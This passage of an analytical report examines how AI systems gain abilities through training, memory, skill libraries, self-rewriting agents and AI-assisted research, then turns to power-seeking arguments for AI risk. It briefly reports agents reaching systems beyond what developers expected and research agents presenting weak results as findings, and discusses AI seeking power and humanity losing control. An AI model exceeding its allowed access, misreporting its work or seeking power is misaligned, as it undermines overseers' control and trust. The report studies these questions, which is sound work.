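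Repeating rare successes alone also can't explain such a large improvement. With eight attempts per round, a model with a one-in-a-million chance would first succeed after about 125,000 rounds on average. If training raises its chance to one in two much sooner than that, the model must have learned something from easier problems and applied it to this one. An ability that starts at a 1 per cent success rate is more like Ruth's Hungarian, and one that starts at one in a million is closer to her Turkish, because it takes so many more attempts to find a success.

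### Who is doing the searching?

Reinforcement learning increases what a model can do, but the model doesn't usually decide to undergo it. Its developers choose the problems, write the checker, pay for the computers and decide when to stop. NVIDIA's staff, for example, split their long training into eight runs. They restarted parts of the process when progress stalled, added new kinds of problems, penalised answers that never ended, and changed how many attempts the model made at each problem. In this case the active power to extend the model's abilities belonged mainly to the staff and the training system they controlled.

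The model plays some active part in reinforcement learning, since the search consists of its own attempts. A model that produces varied answers gives training more to select from than one that keeps making the same mistake. But if the model can't start the training, choose the problems or change the rewards, its second-order power is mostly passive. The same is true of the hide-and-seek agents, which found new uses for ramps in a game that OpenAI had set up and could switch off.

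A model could gain some active power if it could influence its own training, for example by choosing which problems to practise or writing the program that checks its answers. It might also look for new methods after training, while people are using it.

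## Can AI systems acquire abilities while they are in use?

AI systems can acquire abilities while people are using them, usually without any change to the model. Training sets a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, and developers normally freeze them before release. A frozen model is like Ruth's neighbour, who can't form lasting memories. He can follow instructions in front of him, and he can do much more if he keeps a notebook and remembers to look in it. Any ability he gains that way belongs to him and the notebook together, so he loses it if someone takes the notebook away.

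For a model, the notebook is part of a *harness*, the software that passes text to the model, runs its commands and manages its files. The same model can have different abilities in different harnesses, so it matters whether we are asking about the model or the whole system.

### What can change when the weights are fixed

The quickest way to give a model a new ability is to change its *context*, the text it reads before it answers. If Ruth's employer numbers its invoices by a peculiar rule, a model that hasn't seen the rule will get the numbers wrong, but it will probably get them right after reading a page that explains the rule. The model's own attempts and their results also become part of the context, so it can correct itself as it works. What it learns lasts until the conversation ends or gets so long that the harness drops the beginning. A person usually supplies the page, though an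 agent that can search the company's files may find it without help.

An agent can keep what it learns after a conversation ends by writing notes. If it discovers that a database rejects dates in American format, it can record this in a file and read it next week. The note saves the agent from repeating the search, but doesn't make it any better at finding things out. Some agents decide what to write down and others follow a routine set by their developers, but in both cases false notes can last as long as true ones.

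A model can write programs that reliably do things it does badly alone, such as adding up a thousand numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and games, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a place to run its own programs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model began a maze-like game by writing a program to find routes. It later added one for combat, one for predicting patrols' movements, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. Such programs last as long as someone keeps the files, though these were of little use outside that game. People provided the workspace, but the model chose which tools to build, so it played a more active part in gaining new abilities than a model usually does in reinforcement learning.

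An agent can also call other systems, such as search engines, laboratory equipment or other models. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 started with an empty folder and directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days. They produced an operating system that runs on a laptop. An agent loses abilities of this kind when it loses access to those systems. People normally decide what an agent can reach, but they can misjudge it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had reached real systems their developers hadn't expected them to reach.

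### Updating the weights during use

*Test-time training* is the exception to the rule that weights stay fixed while a model is in use. Researchers have used it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair is turned into the second, and apply the same change to a new grid.

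Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. A typical system hides the second grid of one pair, trains the model to predict it from the other two pairs, and repeats this for each pair. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, or 24 in all, and swapping the colours gives many more. After this brief training, the model answers the real question. If the system then restores the original weights, the gain lasts for only that puzzle.

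In ARC Prize's 2024 competition, test-time training reached 53.5 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A year later, a team from NVIDIA won with 24 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. That team also generated artificial puzzles for training, so it is hard to say how much its model learned during the test. CompressARC is a clearer case because it has no earlier training and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize puts its score at about 20 to 34 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but they don't depend on abilities learned before the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of this work, concludes that training on individual puzzles can outperform pretrained models.

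In systems like these, a script starts the training whenever a new puzzle arrives, and the model has no control over whether this happens. The model alone therefore has a passive power to learn. An agent that includes the script has an active power, but one that operates automatically, as fire heats whatever it touches.

Developers could keep the new weights instead of restoring the old ones, but this risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material damages older abilities. An agent avoids that risk if it stores what it has learned outside the model.

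### How a skill gets into a library

*Voyager* (2023) describes an early agent that stored its abilities as programs. The agent played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains, one part of the agent chose tasks, another wrote code to carry them out, and a third, the critic, checked the results.

Suppose Voyager has found some iron and tries to make a sword. Its first program fails because there isn't enough iron in the inventory. The critic reports the shortage, so the next program mines more iron first, and it works. Voyager stores that program in its library with a description of what it does. When a later task calls for a sword, such as fighting a zombie, Voyager searches the descriptions, retrieves the program and uses it as one step in a longer program, which it can also store.

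Voyager saves more attempts the more often it reuses a program. If it needs twelve attempts to find a working program for making a sword and one attempt each time it reuses that program, making ten swords takes 21 attempts, compared with 120 if it started from scratch each time.

Voyager could also use its library in a new Minecraft world to solve new tasks that other methods struggled with, so its abilities outlasted the game in which it acquired them. It chose its own tasks, although people had designed the loop that made it keep choosing. It is harder to say how much Voyager learned, because the language model behind it had probably been trained on a lot of text about Minecraft. If so, Voyager was partly turning the model's latent knowledge into working programs. The quality of the library also depended on Voyager's critic, because a faulty program that passed the critic's check could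 cause errors in every later program that used it.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Many newer agents use libraries of written advice called *skills*. Each skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples, which an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested how much skills help by running 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity, with three attempts at each task. With skills that people had selected for the tasks, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent.

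All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. By field, the average gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7). Li and colleagues found that skills helped most when a task needed specialised procedures that are rare in the models' training text. This looks more like learning than unlocking, since the skills supply something the models probably lacked.

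They also had three of the agents write their own skills first and then solve the tasks with only those:

| Agent | Pass rate without skills | Change with human-selected skills | Change with self-written skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

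All three did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Li and colleagues read the records of the attempts and found several causes. Some agents never found the skill folders they had written. In other cases, agents wrote skills instead of working on the task, or confidently wrote instructions that were wrong.

I don't think this shows that agents can't learn from practice. Voyager stored a program only after it had worked, whereas these agents wrote their advice before solving the task. An agent that doesn't know a procedure gains little by writing down its best guess. The successors to the models in the table may also write better skills.

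*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a smaller drop on an earlier version of the benchmark, where self-written skills lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points across its agents. The difference does not establish that agents later got worse at writing skills, because *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the versions contain different tasks and that some of the tasks they share have new instructions or skills. *SoK* also reports that skills made performance worse on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop was 39.3 points, on the kind of task where the model already did well and the skill gave it conflicting advice.

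The right skill is also harder to find in a large library. In Li and colleagues' main test, each task came with its own skills, and agents usually opened them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made 84 of the tasks more realistic by letting agents decide which skills to load and, in some conditions, making them search a collection of about 34,000. Performance dropped substantially as the choice got harder, even when the right skills were still available. Kimi, one of the models, loaded skills especially often but didn't do better as a result. The number of skills in a library is therefore a poor measure of what an agent has gained from it.

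A fairer test of learning from practice would let an agent write a skill after one task and then use it on a similar one. SkillLearnBench, a benchmark described in *Evolve Where It Matters*, would suit this test because it groups tasks into families with several instances each.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

SkillsBench measures how well an agent does with a skill, but not how much experience the agent needs to acquire one. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. The measure takes into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand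 games and the other after a million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only valid definition, and it has predecessors. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) credits H. Woodrow with calling intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", which is very close to Kenny's definition of mind.

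Second-order power depends on time and resources as well as efficiency. Suppose Ruth needs 600 hours to learn Turkish and can spare five hours a week, so she will take 120 weeks. A colleague who learns half as fast needs 1,200 hours, but he can spare twenty hours a week and will finish in 60 weeks. He has more power to speak Turkish by the end of next year, even though Ruth learns more efficiently.

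Chollet's measure also discounts prior knowledge, since a head start isn't a sign of efficient learning. Prior knowledge does count toward second-order power. Ruth's childhood Hungarian is little evidence of how intelligent she is, but it makes the language much easier for her to relearn.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure this kind of efficiency. It consists of 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, though AI models are told that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. A player therefore has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and make a plan.

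Here the player has the whole list of actions but doesn't know what they do, whereas the agent's list is incomplete in the searches that Halpern and colleagues modelled. The player could physically enter the winning moves from the first turn, just as Ruth could enter the combination of her safe.

Each game has several levels. The first is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. In one game, a player who presses keys at random passes the first level about once in 355 tries, while the designers' general limit for random play was one success in 10,000.

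The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. For each level, it is

> (human actions / player's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100 per cent for players who do better than the baseline. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, it scores 25 per cent for that level. In the official runs a model must stop after five times the baseline, so the lowest score for completing a level is 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they carry weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that completes only the first three can get at most 6/15, or 40 per cent.

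The score therefore measures how much searching a model needs, but it counts only moves in the game. A model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points.

ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it hadn't selected for their skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten completed every level. ARC Prize therefore states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this doesn't mean that most people can. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

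### Two harnesses and very different scores

ARC Prize reports results from two harnesses. The *Standard harness* is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. These are scores on private games:

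| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Even so, the best score in the Standard harness rose from below 1 per cent to above 80 per cent in nine months.

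OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol helps to explain the gap between the columns. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model kept having to work out the game again. It could see its past moves and short notes, but it lost the oldest parts of that record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with the same weights, and it wrote only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same explanation. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness.

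Memory was therefore a large part of what these models lacked. Alexis Fox and co-authors took this idea further in the paper that won ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition. According to Faisal, their approach lets the model write code to search a complete history of what it has seen and done.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's top score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. But Gemini 4 Argon gained even more from an adapter than Astra did, so the benefit isn't limited to OpenAI. The adapter only helps a model remember, whereas some other harnesses contain strategies that people worked out for particular games. People had done much of the discovering for one such harness, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

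I would use the Standard scores to compare models. The adapter scores are a better guide to what a product can learn in use, because OpenAI's products preserve reasoning and use compaction.

In the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win. In the Standard harness, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3" for an instruction to lengthen one of the mechanisms on the screen.

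Astra cost much more per game than human testers did. Its best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, and its best run in the adapter cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### General ability or skill at puzzles?

A model that wins these games has discovered something during the test, since the private games are new and deliberately unlike the public ones. But training on many similar games could make discovery easier in this format without helping much elsewhere. ARC Prize believes this happened with the earlier puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. A developer could also generate many games resembling ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. ARC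 Prize tries to discount such preparation, but outsiders can't easily check what a company has trained its model on.

Tufa Labs won the December ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, using a system entered specifically for it. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, though the contest used different private games. If a team can score this high by concentrating on the test, a high score alone doesn't prove a general ability to learn.

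The games also make discovery easier than it often is in life. The player knows from the start that a solution exists, like Ruth facing a safe with a forgotten combination, and doesn't have to find out whether there is a safe at all. A bad move may lose the game, but it can't destroy the player. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that Astra's result doesn't show human-level general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests of this type may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence.

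*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a broader measure for this reason. In simplified form, it is

> average viability × gain in competence / (data + energy + development + time)

where viability is how well the system maintains the conditions for its own existence. A robot that learned quickly but wrecked itself would score badly. The denominator is close to what this report calls search cost, although adding hours to units of energy requires someone to decide how much each is worth. Viability seems less essential to second-order power. A program that relies on people to keep its computer running can still be very good at acquiring abilities, as long as they do.

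Robots are a useful test of whether success at the games carries over. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* on a November 2026 test by the company Artificial Analysis, in which nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before facing unfamiliar scenes. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, despite its near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

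Much of the trouble was with gripping things, so the low scores may partly reflect the robot's hands and controls. The final scores also don't measure how much the models learned from practice. To measure that, Artificial Analysis would have to compare these scores with the same models' scores without the five practice runs.

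## How far can AI systems extend their own abilities by improving themselves?

AI agents can rewrite their own software well enough to more than double their scores on programming tests. It is less clear whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. People use "self-improvement" for at least three processes: an agent rewriting its own tools and code, a model producing material for its own further training, and a model helping a laboratory build its successor.

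New tools or updated weights add to an AI system's own power, but building a successor may not. Suppose Ruth masters Turkish and writes a textbook that helps her niece learn it in half the time. The niece gains an ability, but Ruth's Turkish doesn't improve. A model that helps build its successor likewise keeps its old weights. The successor has the new abilities, and the company that owns both models decides how to use them.

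*Recursive self-improvement* has no agreed meaning either. In a research note, METR (2026) points out that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities help produce better models. Self-improvement in this sense is already happening. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that needs no people.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

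The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical program called the *Gödel machine*, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. For most changes to a real AI system, nobody can produce such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats these steps 80 times:

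1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.
2. Go through the records of the parent's test attempts and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent write that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

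The archive lets the search branch from earlier agents. Two changes on the path to the best agent lowered the score, but later changes to those weaker agents raised it above all previous scores. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without an archive, which always modified its latest working agent. It did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder. Go-Explore solved a similar problem in Atari games by returning to promising places.

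On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, the agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent had scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but part of its gain on those tasks was probably luck, because picking the top scorer from dozens of agents tends to favour one whose score was high by chance. The SWE-bench figure may be a little high for the same reason, since it also comes from tasks that guided the search.

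Many of the changes helped the agent use the same model better. It learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to replace specific text without rewriting the rest. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one, which can turn a high pass@*k* into a high success rate.

This looks more like unlocking abilities the model already had than learning new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search, in the original harness and then in the best one the search had found. Its SWE-bench score rose from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent with the same weights. The same change of harness raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini only from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent, so how much a harness can unlock depends heavily on the model.

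The system could not retrain its model, change how it chose parents, alter the rules of the archive or pick different tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that it still got better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a programming task. To check this, they had the original agent make all the modifications, and scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This is fairly good evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements, at least over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench.

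### Models that write their own lessons

SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), changes the model's weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves fixed. The model writes a *self-edit*, which is material for updating its own weights, for example with facts from a passage it has just read. The system applies the edit and rewards the model if the update improved its answers. *STABLE* (2025) describes SEAL as treating editing as a reinforcement learning problem, so the model practises teaching itself as well as answering questions.

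SEAL is prone to catastrophic forgetting. As the model made more self-edits, its performance on earlier tasks gradually fell. The training had rewarded it for learning each new passage but not for remembering old ones.

Forgetting can limit how much a model learns even if every edit succeeds. Suppose each edit teaches a model one new fact, and each fact it already knows has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the next edit. The model knows about 13 facts on average after 20 edits and about 19 after 60. The average will never exceed 20, because at 20 facts each edit would erase one fact on average, as many as it adds.

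*STABLE* adds a gate that checks each edit for signs of forgetting before accepting it, and blocks or weakens the harmful ones. *Self-Adapting Language Models* suggests the model could also write its own test questions while it still has access to the passage. A gate can't protect an ability that the tests don't cover, so both remedies depend on the quality of the tests, as Voyager's skill library depended on its critic.

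### Improving the search

Suppose Ruth could cut the time she needs to learn any language from 24 months to 16 by first spending ten months on study techniques. Including those ten months, she would need 26 months instead of 24 to learn only Turkish, but 42 instead of 48 to learn both Turkish and Kazakh.

Ruth's capacity to become a better learner is *third-order power*, the capacity to improve one's second-order power. Using it doesn't directly teach her any language, and is worthwhile only if she has enough left to learn.

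The Darwin Gödel Machine has some third-order power, because a better coding agent is usually better at finding further improvements. But people wrote the rules of its search, and it can't change them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and the newer Hyperagents (2026), that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The paper credits both systems with gains in several domains. Editing this procedure is also risky, because a bad edit can spoil every later search.

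The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) changes how the search chooses which agents to develop. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it uses a measure of productivity for a whole *clade*, meaning an agent together with its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 40 per cent of the test tasks and its descendants solve about 41 per cent, while another solves 35 per cent and its descendants solve 50. The first agent ranks higher on an ordinary test score, and the second ranks higher on a clade score. The ordinary score measures first-order power, while the clade score is an attempt to estimate second-order power. A clade score takes more work to obtain, because the descendants have to be produced and tested.

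The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent (2025), which improves its tools while working on a software problem instead of between rounds of testing. AIDE2, which the company Weco released in 2026, improves the tools and instructions of an automated loop for running experiments. It tests proposed changes on separate benchmarks, which should reduce the risk of mistaking a lucky score on one set of tasks for progress.

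### When do gains compound?

A simple recurrence shows how much depends on whether improvements help to produce further improvements. Let *g*ₙ be the gain in round *n*, and suppose that each gain is a fixed multiple *r* of the one before:

> *g*ₙ₊₁ = *r* × *g*ₙ

If the first gain is 10 points, the totals are:

| *r* | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
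| 0.8 | 34 | 45 | 49 | never more than 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | grows steadily |
| 1.2 | 74 | 260 | 1,867 | grows faster and faster |

For *r* below 1, the total approaches *g*₁/(1 − *r*). After five rounds, all three searches seem to be making good progress, and someone who saw only the first two or three rounds might not be able to tell them apart.

Growth can also slow down forever without reaching a ceiling. If the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, each is smaller than the last, but the ratio between successive gains rises towards 1. Their total eventually passes any limit, like the sum of Ruth's discovery chances when they fell as 1/(*t* + 1). However, it grows slowly, and a million rounds would bring it to only about 144.

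Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks a quantity much like *r* into parts. He calls it a reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for the average number of people each patient infects:

> reproduction number = (potential feedback × share that gets through) / increase in difficulty

Suppose one unit of progress could make research 3 per cent more productive, but only 60 per cent of that benefit gets through checking, training and deployment. Suppose that unit also makes the next one 2 per cent harder to find. The ratio of realised benefit to added difficulty is then 3 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.9, so the effect of an improvement fades from one generation of systems to the next. If better checking let 80 per cent of the benefit through, the ratio would be 1.2 and the effect would grow, even though the AI itself was no more capable.

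In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether improvements compound. Rapid progress could come from a bigger budget, and progress can be slow at first even when the reproduction number has just passed 1. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks a stall in AI progress is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. On Burtsev's model, we can't tell from the lack of flattening whether the improvements sustain themselves.

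Compounding also takes time. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to reach a new system, the effect can grow by at most 20 per cent per cycle, or 44 per cent a year. Faster research can't raise this limit unless it also shortens the cycle.

The ratio *r* can also change from one gain to the next. If the first gain is 10 and the ratios are 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the gains are about 10, 15, 18, 16, 10 and 3, so they grow at first and then shrink. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect such spurts because AI will probably help with some parts of research more than others. Efficiency gains are also limited, since software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can at most double it.

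### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback in AI laboratories is strong enough to sustain acceleration without more staff or computers. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that tripling the efficiency of training algorithms adds about seven points to a model's score. To sustain acceleration, a seven-point gain must make research roughly three times as productive, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

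They then compared this with reports from Anthropic's engineers. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. In a survey, engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Even if those 16 points accounted for the entire gain, productivity would have risen by only about 9 per cent per point. To reach 15 per cent, the engineers would have needed to become about twelve times as productive.

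Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the shortfall larger. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and they expect each new point to matter more than earlier ones. METR's note calls the calculation "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration is still possible. The estimate is better evidence about 2025 and early 2026 than about what comes next.

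Anthropic has since published an *R&D Automation Index*, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its own model does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large chunks of the work under close direction, and none was at AL5.

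Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check it. The index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the rest presumably adds some speed, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained twofold acceleration in the company's progress.

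People can also become the slowest part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the part you don't speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. If writing code takes 80 per cent of a project and reviewing it takes 20, writing it instantly makes the project at most five times as fast.

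Earlier in 2026, Anthropic used weaker evidence to argue that its models posed very little risk from automated research. According to a review by METR (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had already passed most of the tests it used. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR added that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

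OpenAI's figures also measure activity more than progress. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But an agent that runs for eight hours counts as one workday however much it gets done. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the number doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

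OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they had more computers to run them on. The agents needed human intervention at least once in over half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

### Research without an answer key

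The Darwin Gödel Machine could improve because every new agent got a score. Researchers often have to decide for themselves what would count as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can do this. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions.

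The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents started with ideas close to those of the original authors, but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed direction, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

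Several of these are failures of search, in which the agents gave up on promising ideas too early, kept going with poor ones, or misjudged how much more searching they could do. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive and the rule for choosing parents ensure that the search can return to an abandoned line. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether to return to one.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, almost all the same failures appeared, so the original harness probably didn't cause them. Both models now have stronger successors.

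Cunningham and colleagues cite a more favourable result from Anthropic. When Anthropic compared research decisions by Claude with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. The two findings are compatible, because an agent could make good individual decisions and still manage a six-day project badly.

### Whose power grows?

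OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. The active power to produce better models therefore belongs mainly to the laboratory, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. The models write code and propose experiments, but helping to build a better model doesn't give them control over it.

A successor could still add to an older model's power indirectly. If the successor advanced the older model's goals, the older model would have power through it, as the mafia godfather does through his henchmen. That would depend on whether the older model could influence its successor's goals. If the successor pursued other goals, its higher test scores would not add to the older model's power.

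A single laboratory may also be too small a unit to study. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold for compounding when none of them does so alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.5 at its rival, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Gains at each laboratory would fade if it were isolated. With the exchange, each unit leads to 1.2 more across the pair, so the gains compound until good ideas get harder to find. Neither laboratory would discover this by measuring only its internal feedback.

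## What changes in the case for AI risk if second-order power counts?

One of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic depends on the claim that many AI agents will seek power, whatever else they want. In Joe Carlsmith's version, as Thorstad sets it out, it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI agents powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe, and people will have strong incentives to build them. It will be much harder to build agents with the goals people intend than to build misaligned agents that still seem worth using. Some of these misaligned agents will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost control completely.

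Second-order power affects the case for AI risk in two ways. AI agents may have reason to seek abilities they lack, in addition to anything else they seek. An agent's power is also harder to measure, because a test of what it can do today may not reveal what it could do next month.

### Reasons to look for new abilities

Omohundro (2008) argues that an AI system could damage itself by changing its own software or hardware, but that some changes would help it reach its goals for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects systems to be "highly motivated to discover" these improvements. Such a system would have reason to search before it knew which changes would help. He also expects systems that don't understand themselves well to study themselves, which could reveal unrecognised abilities as well as faults.

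Most of this depends little on the system's goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If it finds a more efficient algorithm or a way to learn faster, it will play better in every later game.

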